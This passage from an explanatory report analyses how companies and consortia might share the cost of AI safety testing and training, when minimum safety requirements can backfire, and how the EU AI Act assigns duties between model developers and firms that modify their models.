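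Under the model's assumptions, examples do not overlap and come from the same source, so only their number matters. Red-teaming data is less uniform. In the earlier example, the bank's model would give 10 fewer harmful answers after a swap with the school but 30 fewer after a swap with the hospital. A party could also meet its quota with easy prompts or paraphrases of old ones, so a safety exchange would still need to check quality.

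Matching contributions also leaves useful data unshared. If the bank has 100 examples and the school has only 20, the school receives 20 of the bank's examples, although sending it the other 80 would cost almost nothing. Withholding them gives the school a reason to collect more, but until it does, its pupils use a less safe homework tutor.

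## Rules for dividing the cost of shared safety work

When all members of a group get the same safety-trained model, they still have to divide the cost of the training. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2023) list the usual tests for a rule that does this. The group should choose the work that brings it the largest total gain, cover the cost without outside help, and charge no member more than they are willing to pay. The result should also be fair. Economists developed their best-known rules for things like runways, dikes and taxes, so most of the AI examples that follow are hypothetical.

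### Paying by need: the airport rule

Large planes need a longer runway than small ones. One rule for landing charges divides the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the planes that need it, so all planes are charged for the first stretch and only the largest are charged for the last.

Safety testing could work the same way. Suppose the school needs a basic test of common harmful requests, which costs 2. The bank also needs jailbreak tests, which bring the cost to 5. The hospital needs both kinds of test, plus long conversations in which experts try to draw out dangerous advice, which bring the cost to 9.

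| Testing | Added cost | School pays | Bank pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harmful requests | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Expert conversations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Total | 9 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 6.17 |

Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that these payments are the Shapley value, which here is the average amount each party adds to the cost across all possible orders of joining. The hospital adds 9 in the two orders where it joins first, 7 in the one where only the school joins before it, and 4 in the other three, for an average of 6.17. The airport rule gives the same answer without calculating the added cost for every order, which would be impractical for hundreds of users.

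No party or group could pay less by leaving. The school and the bank would together pay 5 for their own testing, compared with 2.83 under the rule. The bank and the hospital would together pay 9 without the school, compared with 8.33 under the rule. A group that leaves still has to buy every layer its members need, but has fewer members to share the cost.

The rule uses only costs, so it cannot show whether the work is worth doing. *Airport Problems* (2014), a survey of the subject, assumes that the facility should accommodate everyone. If the expert conversations were worth only 3 to the hospital, the rule would still charge it 4 for them.

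An airport can see how big a plane is, but a safety consortium may have to ask its members what they need. If the bank claims to need only the basic test, its bill falls from 2.17 to 0.67 and the hospital's rises to 7.67. The testers still look for jailbreaks because the hospital needs that work. The organiser could refuse to show the bank those results, but if the developer fixes the faults in the shared model, the bank benefits anyway. The hospital has less opportunity to understate its needs, since nobody else would pay for the expert conversations if it denied needing them.

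### Paying by benefit: Lindahl prices

Another approach is to charge each party according to what the work is worth to it. *Just Taxation* (Lindahl, 1958) considers how a richer and a poorer group of taxpayers might divide the cost of public services by paying different prices for them.

Suppose a safety-training job costs 90 and is worth 48 to the hospital, 40 to the bank and 10 to the school. The total value is 98, so the job is worth doing. If the parties pay in proportion to their benefits, the hospital pays 44.1, the bank 36.7 and the school 9.2, and each pays slightly less than the job is worth to it.

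Only the hospital knows what the job is worth to it, so it can understate that value to lower its share of the cost. If it claims a value of 40, the reported total is 90, the job still goes ahead, and the hospital saves about 4. But if the bank also understates its value and claims 36, the reported total is only 86 and a worthwhile job does not happen.

The temptation is stronger when the group can also choose *how much* work to buy. Take the earlier formula, in which *x* units of effort make a model safe with probability 1 − 1/(1 + *x*) and each unit costs 1. If a safe model is worth *v*ᵢ to party *i*, its Lindahl price per unit is the value to it of the last unit:

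*p*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ / (1 + *x*)²

Suppose a safe model is worth 15 to the hospital, 6 to the bank and 4 to the school. The group does best by buying 4 units of safety work, with the hospital paying 0.60 per unit, the bank 0.24 and the school 0.16. These prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at its own price each party wants exactly 4 units. If the school claims that safety is worth nothing to it, the others buy about 3.6 units, and the probability of a safe model falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. The school loses 0.07 from the lower probability but saves 0.64 in payments. The bank and the hospital could gain in the same way, but if all three tried it, they would buy no safety work.

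Stopping parties from influencing their own prices can weaken this incentive. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) describes a scheme for computer security in which each party proposes how much everyone should spend and at what prices. The organiser averages the proposed amounts and calculates each party's price from the prices two other parties proposed. It also adds a penalty for proposals that differ from a neighbour's. When no party can gain by changing its proposal alone, the spending is best for the group and the payments between parties add up to zero.

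*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) adapts this idea to AI. In its setting, several parties train one model together while keeping their own data private. Each party is reimbursed for the cost of providing its data and pays a charge based on how much it benefits from everyone's data. If the parties are identical and contribute equally, no money changes hands.

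Payments based on the Shapley value lead parties to provide too much data, because they reward each party partly for what its data would have added to smaller groups, where data is scarcer and so more valuable. They can also leave a party worse off than if it had trained alone, which does not happen under the Lindahl-style scheme as long as nobody's data harms anyone else's results.

However, the scheme is less fair by the Shapley standard. In one example with three unequal parties, one received 80% of its Shapley value and another received 139%. The scheme also requires each party's data to be useful to at least three of the parties. Alkarmi and colleagues have not yet developed a procedure for real parties to reach the right proposals.

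### The pivotal mechanism

*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) describes a way to make honest reporting each party's best choice. The organiser fixes everyone's share of the cost in advance, so that no party can reduce its share by lying. It then asks each party what the work is worth to them and goes ahead if the reported values add up to more than the cost. A party whose report changes the decision, called a pivotal party, pays an extra charge equal to the net loss this change causes the others.

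In the job that costs 90, an equal share is 30 each.

| | Hospital | Bank | School | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the job | 48 | 40 | 10 | 98 |
| Equal share of the cost | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Gain before the extra charge | 18 | 10 | −20 | 8 |
| Extra charge | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Final gain | 8 | 8 | −20 | −4 |

The job goes ahead because the gains exceed the losses by 8. Without the hospital's report, the other two would have a combined loss of 10 and would reject the job, so the hospital pays 10. Without the bank's report, the other two would have a combined loss of 2, so the bank pays 2. The school pays nothing extra because the job would go ahead without its report.

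The hospital cannot gain by lying. Any claim above 40 leads to the same decision and the same charge. A claim below 40 stops the job, and the hospital loses its gain of 8. The school could stop the job by claiming a value of 0, but it would then be pivotal and have to pay 28, the amount the hospital and the bank would lose. That is more than the 20 it loses if the job goes ahead.

The organiser now has 12 more than it needs, but returning the money to the parties would give them a reason to misstate their values. If the organiser promised to divide any surplus equally, each party would get back 4. If the hospital then claimed a value of 42 instead of 48, the job would still go ahead, but the bank's charge would rise from 2 to 8. The surplus would grow to 18, and the hospital would get back 6 instead of 4. The organiser therefore has to send the money outside the group, for example to public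 safety research, which leaves the three parties together 4 worse off than if nobody had proposed the job.

A different design cannot avoid this trade-off altogether. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) developed a broader family of payment rules that encourage honesty, for companies whose head office depends on reports from its divisions. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) proved that this family includes every rule under which honesty is always best and the group always makes the best decision. Such rules generally leave a surplus or a deficit.

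The surplus shrinks as the initial shares get closer to the true benefits. If the organiser had fixed shares of 44, 37 and 9, each party would gain, nobody would be pivotal and there would be no surplus. But to choose those shares, the organiser would already have to know roughly how much each party benefits, which is what it is trying to find out. Clarke calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that with more than ten participants and shares about 10% off, the surplus would be at most 0.05% of the cost. In the three-party example, it is 13%.

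Small groups also make collusion easier. If the hospital and the bank each claim a value of 60, neither is pivotal, so both avoid the extra charge. They could use the same trick to get a job approved that costs more than it is worth, at the school's expense.

The school has little reason to join, since it loses 20 even when everyone is honest. It could also have to pay for work that never happens. If the job were worth nothing to the school, saying so honestly would stop the job, and the school would have to pay 28. Fryxell objects in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* that nobody should pay if nothing is produced. Fryxell's alternative avoids this, but it is meant for a large population and a government that can tax.

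#### A version for shared AI models

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet discuss a 1975 model by Groves and Loeb in which firms share the cost of an input they all use, and a central agency knows only what they report about its value. A shared AI model fits this description well. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply a similar approach to groups that want one language model to reflect their different preferences.

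Each group reports its size and supplies a program that scores answers according to its taste. The provider trains the model to make the groups' total satisfaction as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually get a model it likes better by exaggerating. Sun and colleagues therefore charge group *i*

*p*ᵢ = *W*₋ᵢ(model trained without *i*) − *W*₋ᵢ(model trained for everyone)

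where *W*₋ᵢ is the satisfaction of all the other groups, less the penalty. As in Clarke's mechanism, each group pays for the loss it causes the others.

They tested this on a small Llama model with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. A group that overstated its size, or misreported its preferences to counteract the other group's, got a model it liked better. But its payment rose by more than its benefit, so it did best by reporting honestly in every case they tried. Without such payments, a group that exaggerated its taste for humour could make the shared model less safe.

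Calculating the exact charges requires an extra training run for each group, so a model for ten groups would need eleven runs. The provider can instead estimate the charges from versions of the model saved during the main run, but then reporting preferences honestly is no longer guaranteed to be each group's best strategy. The charges depend on how much the groups' preferences conflict, not on what the training costs, so they may not cover the cost of training.

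### When non-payers benefit anyway

If the school can use the improved model without paying, it has even more reason to stay out. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that when outsiders benefit too, no system of taxes and rewards can always achieve three things at once: the best amount of security for the group, a budget without a deficit, and willing participation by everyone.

In the five-party example, the training costs 100 and would still be worth doing if any one party left. If the weights are downloadable, each party can therefore leave and still get its benefit for free, so no rule can raise any of the 100 while keeping all five willing to stay. If the weights are private, a party that leaves gets nothing, so each would readily pay an equal share of 20.

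The proof doesn't rule out success in particular cases. If only three of the five parties are left, for instance, each may keep paying because the work would stop without its contribution. Payments between parties are also useful when some depend heavily on others' work. For example, a bank and a hospital that rely on a developer's safety training could pay the developer to do more of it.

### Assurance contracts

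An assurance contract tries to put every member of a larger group in the same position as those three. Members promise to pay, but the promises bind only if enough of them sign. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. Residents may refuse to help because they fear wasting effort on a dike that ends up too low, or because they hope others will build it. If the mayor starts work only when everyone has agreed to help, no effort is wasted and nobody can benefit without helping.

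The five parties could each promise to pay 20 if all five sign. But the bank may expect the school to refuse and decide not to spend its lawyers' time on the contract. If the others think the same way, nobody signs, which confirms their expectations. When signing has even a small cost, Tabarrok finds two stable outcomes: everyone signs or nobody does.

His solution is for an organiser to pay the signers if the contract fails. Suppose the organiser charges each party 25 if all five sign, and otherwise pays 2 to each party that signed.

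| | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank signs | Gains 40 − 25 = 15 | Gains 2 |
| Bank refuses | Gains 0 | Gains 0 |

The bank does better by signing, no matter what it expects the others to do, and the same is true of the other four. All five sign, so the organiser never has to pay the 2 and earns a profit of 25. Competition between organisers would push the price down towards 20. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which contracts of this kind led groups to fund more public goods.

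The organiser has to choose a price that every signer will accept. If the training were worth only 10 to the school, the school would refuse to pay 25. The contract would fail, and the organiser would owe the other four a total of 8. The organiser could have asked only those four to sign and let the school benefit for free, but it would have had to know in advance how little the school valued the training.

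When there are many users, the organiser can only guess how much each one values the work. Tabarrok considers a large group whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The organiser's most profitable contract then requires about half of them to sign, and it fails half the time even if the work costs nothing to produce. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions. When valuations are uncertain, the organiser's profit grows only with the square root of the number of users, so a hundred times as many users would bring in only ten times the profit.

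A party might also doubt that one refusal would end the work. If the school refuses, the other four still have 60 to gain from a new contract without it. A school that expects this has a good reason to refuse the first contract. Tabarrok's model has only one round, so it leaves this problem out.

### Which rule suits which model

| Rule | Covers the cost? | Is honesty the best choice? | Will everyone join? | What the organiser needs to know |
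|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport rule | Yes | Not if parties can hide their needs | Yes, if outsiders get nothing and each party's testing is worth its price | Each party's needs and the cost of each layer |
| Lindahl prices | Yes, if reports are honest | No | Yes, if outsiders get nothing | What the work is worth to each party |
| Pivotal mechanism | Yes, usually with a surplus | Yes, unless parties collude | No, some may lose | Each party's report of its value |
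| Plain assurance contract | Yes, if enough sign | Parties may refuse because they expect others to | Possibly | The cost and a price that enough parties will accept |
| Tabarrok's contract | Yes, if enough sign; otherwise the organiser pays | Signing is best if every signature is necessary and the price is below each party's value | Yes, under the same conditions | A price that every necessary signer will accept |

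The airport rule is probably the most practical for a closed consortium that shares testing, because the organiser can check most claims about which tests each member needs. A hospital, for example, would find it hard to pretend that it doesn't need medical tests. Lindahl prices depend on how many dollars a safer model is worth to each member, which is much harder to check.

The pivotal mechanism suits an organisation whose members cannot leave. A health ministry, for example, could use it to decide on safety training for a model that all its public hospitals share. The ministry could keep the surplus for other work and cover a hospital's losses, as long as the compensation did not depend on that hospital's own report.

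Two recent proposals would use related ideas to govern AI more broadly. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) builds on contracts that take effect only when contributions reach a target. The people affected by an AI agent would help decide what it may do, and a signed licence to use computing power would enforce the decision. The scheme depends on being able to cut off that computing power, so it would not work for a model that people run on their own machines. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a regulator arranges deals between AI labs to share computing power or data, and charges a fee on each deal to pay for alignment research. The fee has to be large enough to offset the speed the labs gain by cooperating.

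The rules in the table are designs rather than descriptions of existing practice. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish its members' individual fees, so outsiders can't tell whether it follows any of them.

For downloadable weights, an assurance contract is the most promising voluntary option, because it doesn't require the developer to exclude anyone afterwards. It works best when a few large users would gain most of the benefit and the organiser knows who they are. A developer could offer the contract before releasing a model, but its main users may not yet know that they will want the model. Microsoft could hardly have promised to pay for safer R1 weights before it knew how good R1 was. After the release, Microsoft or another firm could have offered R1's largest hosts a contract to pay for one safer copy. But by then each host could also wait to see whether Microsoft would pay for the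 work alone, which it did.

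## When a safety requirement on one party lowers safety

When the users of a shared model won't pay for safety work voluntarily, a government can require it. One way is to set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that one or more parties must reach. If the floor applies to the bank's chatbot, the bank must either meet it or withdraw the chatbot. The developer of the underlying model can also react to the floor. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that the developer's reaction can leave the chatbot less safe than before.

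They extend the revenue-sharing game of *Fine-Tuning Games*. A regulator announces any floors, and a developer and an adapter then agree how to split the revenue from a product. The developer raises the product's safety from 0 to β₀, and the adapter raises it further to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r*β₁. If the developer's share is δ, the two parties earn

developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

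adapter: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Because costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last. The factors *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for each party. Safety has no natural unit here, so the numbers below show only the direction of each effect.

### A worked example

Suppose *r* is 4, both cost factors are 1, and the split is fixed at half each. Each party then receives 2 for every unit of final safety.

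The adapter moves last. If it adds *x* units of safety, it gains 2*x* and pays *x*², so it does best by adding 1, however much safety the developer has already added. The developer can predict this, so it expects a final safety of β₀ + 1. Its profit is 2(β₀ + 1) − β₀², which is largest when β₀ is 1. Final safety is therefore 2, and each party earns 4 − 1 = 3.

The two parties could earn more by cooperating. For any final level β₁, splitting the work equally costs least and gives a total profit of 4β₁ − β₁²/2. This is largest at β₁ = 4, where each party adds 2 and earns 4. But the adapter would not keep a promise to do this. Once the developer had reached 2, the adapter would earn only 4 by continuing to 4, but 5 by stopping at 3, which would leave the developer with 2.

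Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter to reach 1.8, below the 2 the product already reaches, and requires nothing of the developer. If the developer still invests 1, nothing changes and it earns 3. If it invests nothing, the adapter has to reach 1.8 alone. That costs the adapter 1.8² = 3.24, and its half of the revenue is 3.6, so it keeps 0.36 and stays in business. The developer also receives 3.6 but has no costs, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

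Without the floor, the developer would lose by doing this, because the adapter would stop at 1 and the developer would earn only 2. The floor guarantees the developer a safer product than the adapter would otherwise deliver alone.

By the same calculation, a floor between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. A developer that invests nothing earns twice the floor, which is more than 3 only if the floor is above 1.5, and a floor of 2 or more cannot reduce safety below 2. Safety falls most, by about a quarter, when the floor is just above 1.5.

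| Floor | Developer's level (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Adapter 2.7 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Developer 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Developer 1.5, adapter 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.15 | 3.96 |
| Developer 2, adapter 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A strict safety floor on the adapter alone does raise safety, but at the adapter's expense. With a floor of 2.7, the adapter would lose money if it did all the safety work itself, so the developer does just enough to keep it from leaving. The developer's earnings rise to 5.26, while the adapter's fall to zero.

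Both parties gain from floors of 1.5 on the developer and 2.7 on the adapter. The developer spends 1.5² = 2.25 and keeps 5.4 − 2.25 = 3.15. The adapter adds 1.2, spends 1.44 and keeps 3.96. Floors of 2 and 4 would bring them to the joint optimum. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of regulation a commitment device, because each party can invest knowing that the other must do its part. They suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

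### When a floor backfires

The example generalizes. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with squared costs and a split that gives each party something, there is always some floor on the adapter that lowers safety. A particular floor does so under two conditions. It must be below the safety the product would have had without it, and the developer must earn more than before by doing only enough to keep the adapter in business.

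A regulator can therefore avoid the problem by setting the floor at or above products' current level of safety. The regulator must first measure that level, and one floor may have to cover products that differ widely.

The range of floors that lower safety also depends on how the revenue is split. If the developer in the example received 20% of the revenue, only floors between 1.8 and 2 would lower safety. At 80%, the range would start at about 1.2. A developer with a larger share gains more from a product that someone else has to make safe.

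The researchers also simulate a developer whose model three adapters use in different fields. Each party chooses how much to improve both performance and safety. Setting a minimum safety level of 1.2 for the adapters alone makes two of the three products less safe than they would be without regulation, and lowers the sum of the three safety levels. Setting a minimum for the developer alone makes all three products slightly safer. Requiring 0.8 from the developer and 1.2 from the adapters preserves that gain and further improves the least safe product.

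A larger set of simulations varies the safety floors and the split across 49,686 games with a single adapter. Floors lower safety when they fall mainly on the adapter and are just below the unregulated level. The researchers then vary how much work on safety raises the cost of work on performance. When only the adapter faces a floor, the developer works only on performance and leaves safety to the adapter.

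### If the parties can renegotiate

A fixed split is a reasonable assumption if the parties signed their contract before the regulator announced the floor. In the full model, they bargain after the announcement, and the result depends on how they bargain.

Suppose the developer and the adapter choose the revenue split that gives them the largest total profit. With a safety floor of 1.8, the developer gets about 89% of the revenue under the paper's formulas. It then invests 0.9 in safety instead of nothing, because the adapter could not otherwise afford to comply. Safety is still only 1.8, and the adapter makes no profit.

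A Nash bargain, which maximizes the product of the two parties' profits, protects the adapter better. The parties would cut the developer's share to just under 20%, where the developer no longer gains by stopping, and safety would stay at 2. A floor of 1.9 would still lower safety, because the developer's share would have to fall below 10% to prevent it, and the parties would not cut it that far under a Nash bargain. Renegotiation can therefore narrow the range of harmful floors without eliminating it. Laufer and colleagues report that in their own example, a floor 2% below the unregulated level lowers safety under four different bargaining rules.

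### A model in which floors never reduce investment

Tsoy reaches the opposite conclusion for a supplier that serves many competing firms. In that model, a minimum safety requirement on the firms never reduces safety investment by either the firms or the supplier.

A required minimum below the firms' own target changes nothing, because they would have exceeded it anyway. In the earlier ten-firm example, each firm's target was 8 units of effective safety data, and the supplier provided 2.5 of them by collecting 6.25 units of its own. If a regulator requires 12, each firm adds 9.5 units instead of 5.5, and the supplier still collects 6.25.

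With forty firms, a safety floor on the firms makes the supplier do more. Without regulation, the supplier collects about 74 units of data, which gives every firm an effective level of 8.6, and the firms add nothing. If the floor is 9, the supplier collects 81 units, enough for every firm to meet it. If the floor is 12, the supplier collects 100 units, which gives each firm a level of 10, and each firm adds the remaining 2. The supplier does more because each unit now saves forty firms from buying data that the law requires, and it receives part of that saving in fees.

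A floor on the supplier doesn't reduce total investment either, but it may not make products safer. In the ten-firm example, requiring the supplier to collect 25 units would remove duplicated work but leave final safety at 8. Once the firms stop adding data, a higher floor on the supplier increases safety. In either case, a floor that is too strict can drive companies out of the market.

### Why the two models disagree

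| | Revenue-sharing model | Supplier and competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| When the parties agree on payment | Before the developer invests | After the supplier invests |
| What the payment depends on | Revenue from the product | The firm's gain from the model, including savings on safety data |
| What happens without a floor if upstream work falls | Final safety falls by the same amount | Firms make up the loss until they reach their target |
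| Effect of a weak floor on adapters | Can lower safety | None |
| Effect of a strict floor on adapters | Raises safety, possibly at the expense of the adapter's whole profit | Raises safety, and the supplier does as much as before or more |

In the revenue-sharing model, the developer gets 3.6 whether or not it helps the adapter reach 1.8. Helping would save the adapter money, but the developer would receive none of the saving. In Tsoy's model, the supplier negotiates later, when both sides can see how much work it has saved the firm, and it collects a fraction of that saving.

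Tsoy attributes the disagreement partly to the squared costs in the revenue-sharing model, and partly to the model not explicitly accounting for competition and bargaining. A variation on the worked example, which appears in neither paper, suggests that squared costs are not enough to cause backfiring. The variation keeps the same costs and *r* = 4, but the developer invests first. The parties then agree on a fee that gives each half of what remains after the adapter pays for its own safety work.

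Since the fee is fixed before the adapter starts, the adapter keeps all the revenue from any further improvement and adds 2 units of safety instead of 1. The developer again invests 1, so final safety is 3. The developer earns 3 and the adapter earns 4. If the adapter now faces a floor of 1.8, the developer would earn only 2 by investing nothing, so it keeps investing. A floor of 3.6 raises the developer's investment from 1 to 1.2, because the developer now shares the cost of compliance through a lower fee.

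A share of the adapter's profit, agreed in advance, would have the same effect in this variation. Timing matters mainly because it affects whether the developer is paid for making the adapter's job easier. If the parties negotiate late, the developer is still in a weak position to recover what it has spent, which economists call the hold-up problem.

### Which contracts resemble each model

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is a clear example of a split fixed in advance. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Quartz (2026) reports that the percentage is 20%. OpenAI will so develop several generations of models under a split it has already agreed to.

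The match isn't exact. Total payments are capped, and once OpenAI reaches the cap, Microsoft will gain nothing more from this arrangement when OpenAI's revenue grows. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032 but no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, so if a safer model brings in more customers for Microsoft's own products, OpenAI gets no percentage of those sales.

According to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*, a court filing showed that Meta receives a percentage of what some companies earn by hosting its open-weight model, Llama. The filing does not name the companies. If such a deal also covers future versions of Llama, Meta will have agreed to the revenue split before it does the safety training for those versions.

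Fees for using a finished model are closer to Tsoy's timing, because the developer has already trained the model when other firms start paying. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes how developers such as OpenAI charge other firms to adapt a model and then again each time they use it. Harvey and Thomson Reuters built legal assistants this way. A large customer may be able to negotiate a price that reflects how much further work the model needs, as Tsoy assumes, but a small school would probably have to accept the listed price.

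Developers usually base the adaptation fee on how much data a firm uses for training, a feature missing from both safety models. If a floor forces firms to do more safety training on the developer's servers, the developer collects more in fees. Unless those fees only cover its computing costs, it has a reason to leave some safety work to its customers.

### When a threshold changes how open a model is

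A rule can also affect whether adapters can do safety work at all. Qiu and colleagues study rules that exempt sufficiently open models from some legal costs. Openness, ω, runs from 0 for a fully closed model to 1 for a model whose components are all public and unrestricted. A regulator sets a threshold θ, and a developer whose model falls below it pays a penalty *p*.

Opening the model makes it cheaper for others to improve. It also moves the cost of running the model from the developer to the adapter. But the developer trades usage fees for a smaller gain in reputation, and pays to document and release the model. If the model's performance is α₀ at first and α₁ after adaptation, the developer keeps it closed and pays the penalty when

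*p* < θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − *c*α₁)

Here δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is its gain in reputation per unit of performance, and *c* is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. The right-hand side is what the developer loses by opening the model just enough to qualify, if performance stays the same. A higher threshold therefore needs a higher penalty to have any effect.

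Openness can also raise performance, which reduces this loss. In an example with a fixed split and a weak model (α₀ = 0.1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, *c* = 0.01), the developer earns 0.049 if the model is closed. If the developer meets a threshold of 0.5, adaptation raises performance from 0.1 to about 0.29, but the developer earns only 0.034, so it will comply only if the penalty is above about 0.015. Compliance would raise the adapter's profit from 0.05 to 0.14.

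Qiu and colleagues find that when the developer and adapter can renegotiate the split, some rules for weak models leave both better off. For stronger models, a higher threshold mostly transfers profit from the developer to the adapter. If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the developer keeps the model closed and both parties lose. If the penalty and threshold are both very high, the developer may not release the model at all.

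Qiu and colleagues leave safety risks out of their model, so it doesn't show whether openness makes products safer. If a rule leads a developer to open its AI model, the hospital could add its own safety training, but a fraudster could also remove the developer's.

### What data would test these models

These results are all theoretical. None of the papers documents a company changing its safety spending in response to a floor, and both safety models assume that the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly. Qiu and colleagues compare their predictions with real releases and find that more capable models tend to be more closed. That fits their model, but it doesn't show how developers respond to a threshold or a penalty.

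A test of backfiring would need a rule that binds adapters but not developers. Researchers would measure the safety of the developer's model and of the finished products before and after the rule, and compare them with similar models that the rule did not affect, because safety methods improve over time anyway. Changes in the developer's own work would be more informative than whether finished products cluster exactly at the floor, since both theoretical models predict such clustering for some floors. Laufer and colleagues predict that the developer's safety work will fall after a weak floor when the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, while Tsoy predicts that it will stay the same or rise when the parties negotiate fees afterwards.

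Outsiders can measure some of this by running a public test such as HarmBench on successive open-weight models and on the products built from them. Spending and contract terms are harder to obtain. Quartz's figure for OpenAI's payments came from an unnamed source, and Meta's revenue sharing became public through a lawsuit. A regulator could ask companies to disclose, in confidence, what they spend on safety, when they agreed on their fees and what those fees depend on. It would need to start asking before a floor takes effect so that it could compare spending before and after.

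## How the EU AI Act assigns duties for a shared model

The European Union's AI Act already divides duties between the developers of AI models and the firms that build on them. A developer's duties depend on how much computing went into its model and whether the model is open source. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply these rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

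The rules cover general-purpose models. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's individual arithmetic steps) and it can generate either language or text-based images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "systemic risk", meaning its advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm.

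| Provider's duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
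| Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

None of these duties requires safety training for models below the systemic-risk threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendment that took effect in July 2026, lists no changes to the duties.

### Which member of a consortium is the provider

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider does not have to be based in the EU or charge for the model. A repository such as Hugging Face does not become the provider by hosting someone else's model.

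According to the European Commission, when a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. In the Nemotron Coalition, the provider would probably be NVIDIA, which brought the members together, supplies the computing and plans to use the result for its own Nemotron family. A member that only supplied evaluation datasets would then have no duties as a provider. The provider is less obvious for Apertus, which two universities and a supercomputing centre built as partners. A volunteer project like BLOOM might fall outside the rules, because they cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, though giving a model away can count as commercial activity.

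Suppose the bank, the school and the hospital pay a university to train a joint model, and the hospital coordinates the project and releases the model. The hospital then has to produce the documents and, if the model has systemic risk, carry out the evaluations. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a coordinator with a turnover below €500 million could still be fined €15 million. Each member would rather another member coordinated. They can share the cost of compliance by contract, but the guidelines give no rule for dividing it.

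A developer outside the EU can also leave the duties to a customer. If the developer's licence clearly excludes the EU, and a software company builds the model into a homework tutor and sells the tutor there anyway, the company becomes the model's provider and has to document a model it didn't train.

### When a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider

A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough measure, the European Commission counts the firm as a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

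Suppose a developer used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with 70 billion parameters. The threshold is then a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A common estimate is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token of text.

| | Hospital adds medical and safety examples | Company adds text in new languages |
|---|---|---|
| Additional text | 100 million tokens | 6 trillion tokens |
| Additional computing | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
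| Share of the original computing | 0.0007% | 42% |
| Becomes a provider? | No | Yes |

The language company would have to document only its own changes and the text it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company would take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission within two weeks.

If a firm can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one without. In the example, this would lower the threshold from about 4.8 trillion tokens of added text to 79 billion. A developer that publishes its computing figure therefore keeps some of its users from becoming providers.

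Safety training is very unlikely to exceed the compute threshold. Microsoft retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 460,000 examples. Even if each example was 10,000 tokens long and the training used all 671 billion parameters for every token, Microsoft would have needed less than 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the lowest threshold. Firms can therefore add safety training without taking on a provider's duties.

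Someone who removes a model's safety training by fine-tuning it to answer every harmful request may use no more computing than the hospital. That modification would fall below the computing threshold, though the broader test could still apply because it includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission chose a measure that firms can check easily, and it expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

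### What open-source developers escape

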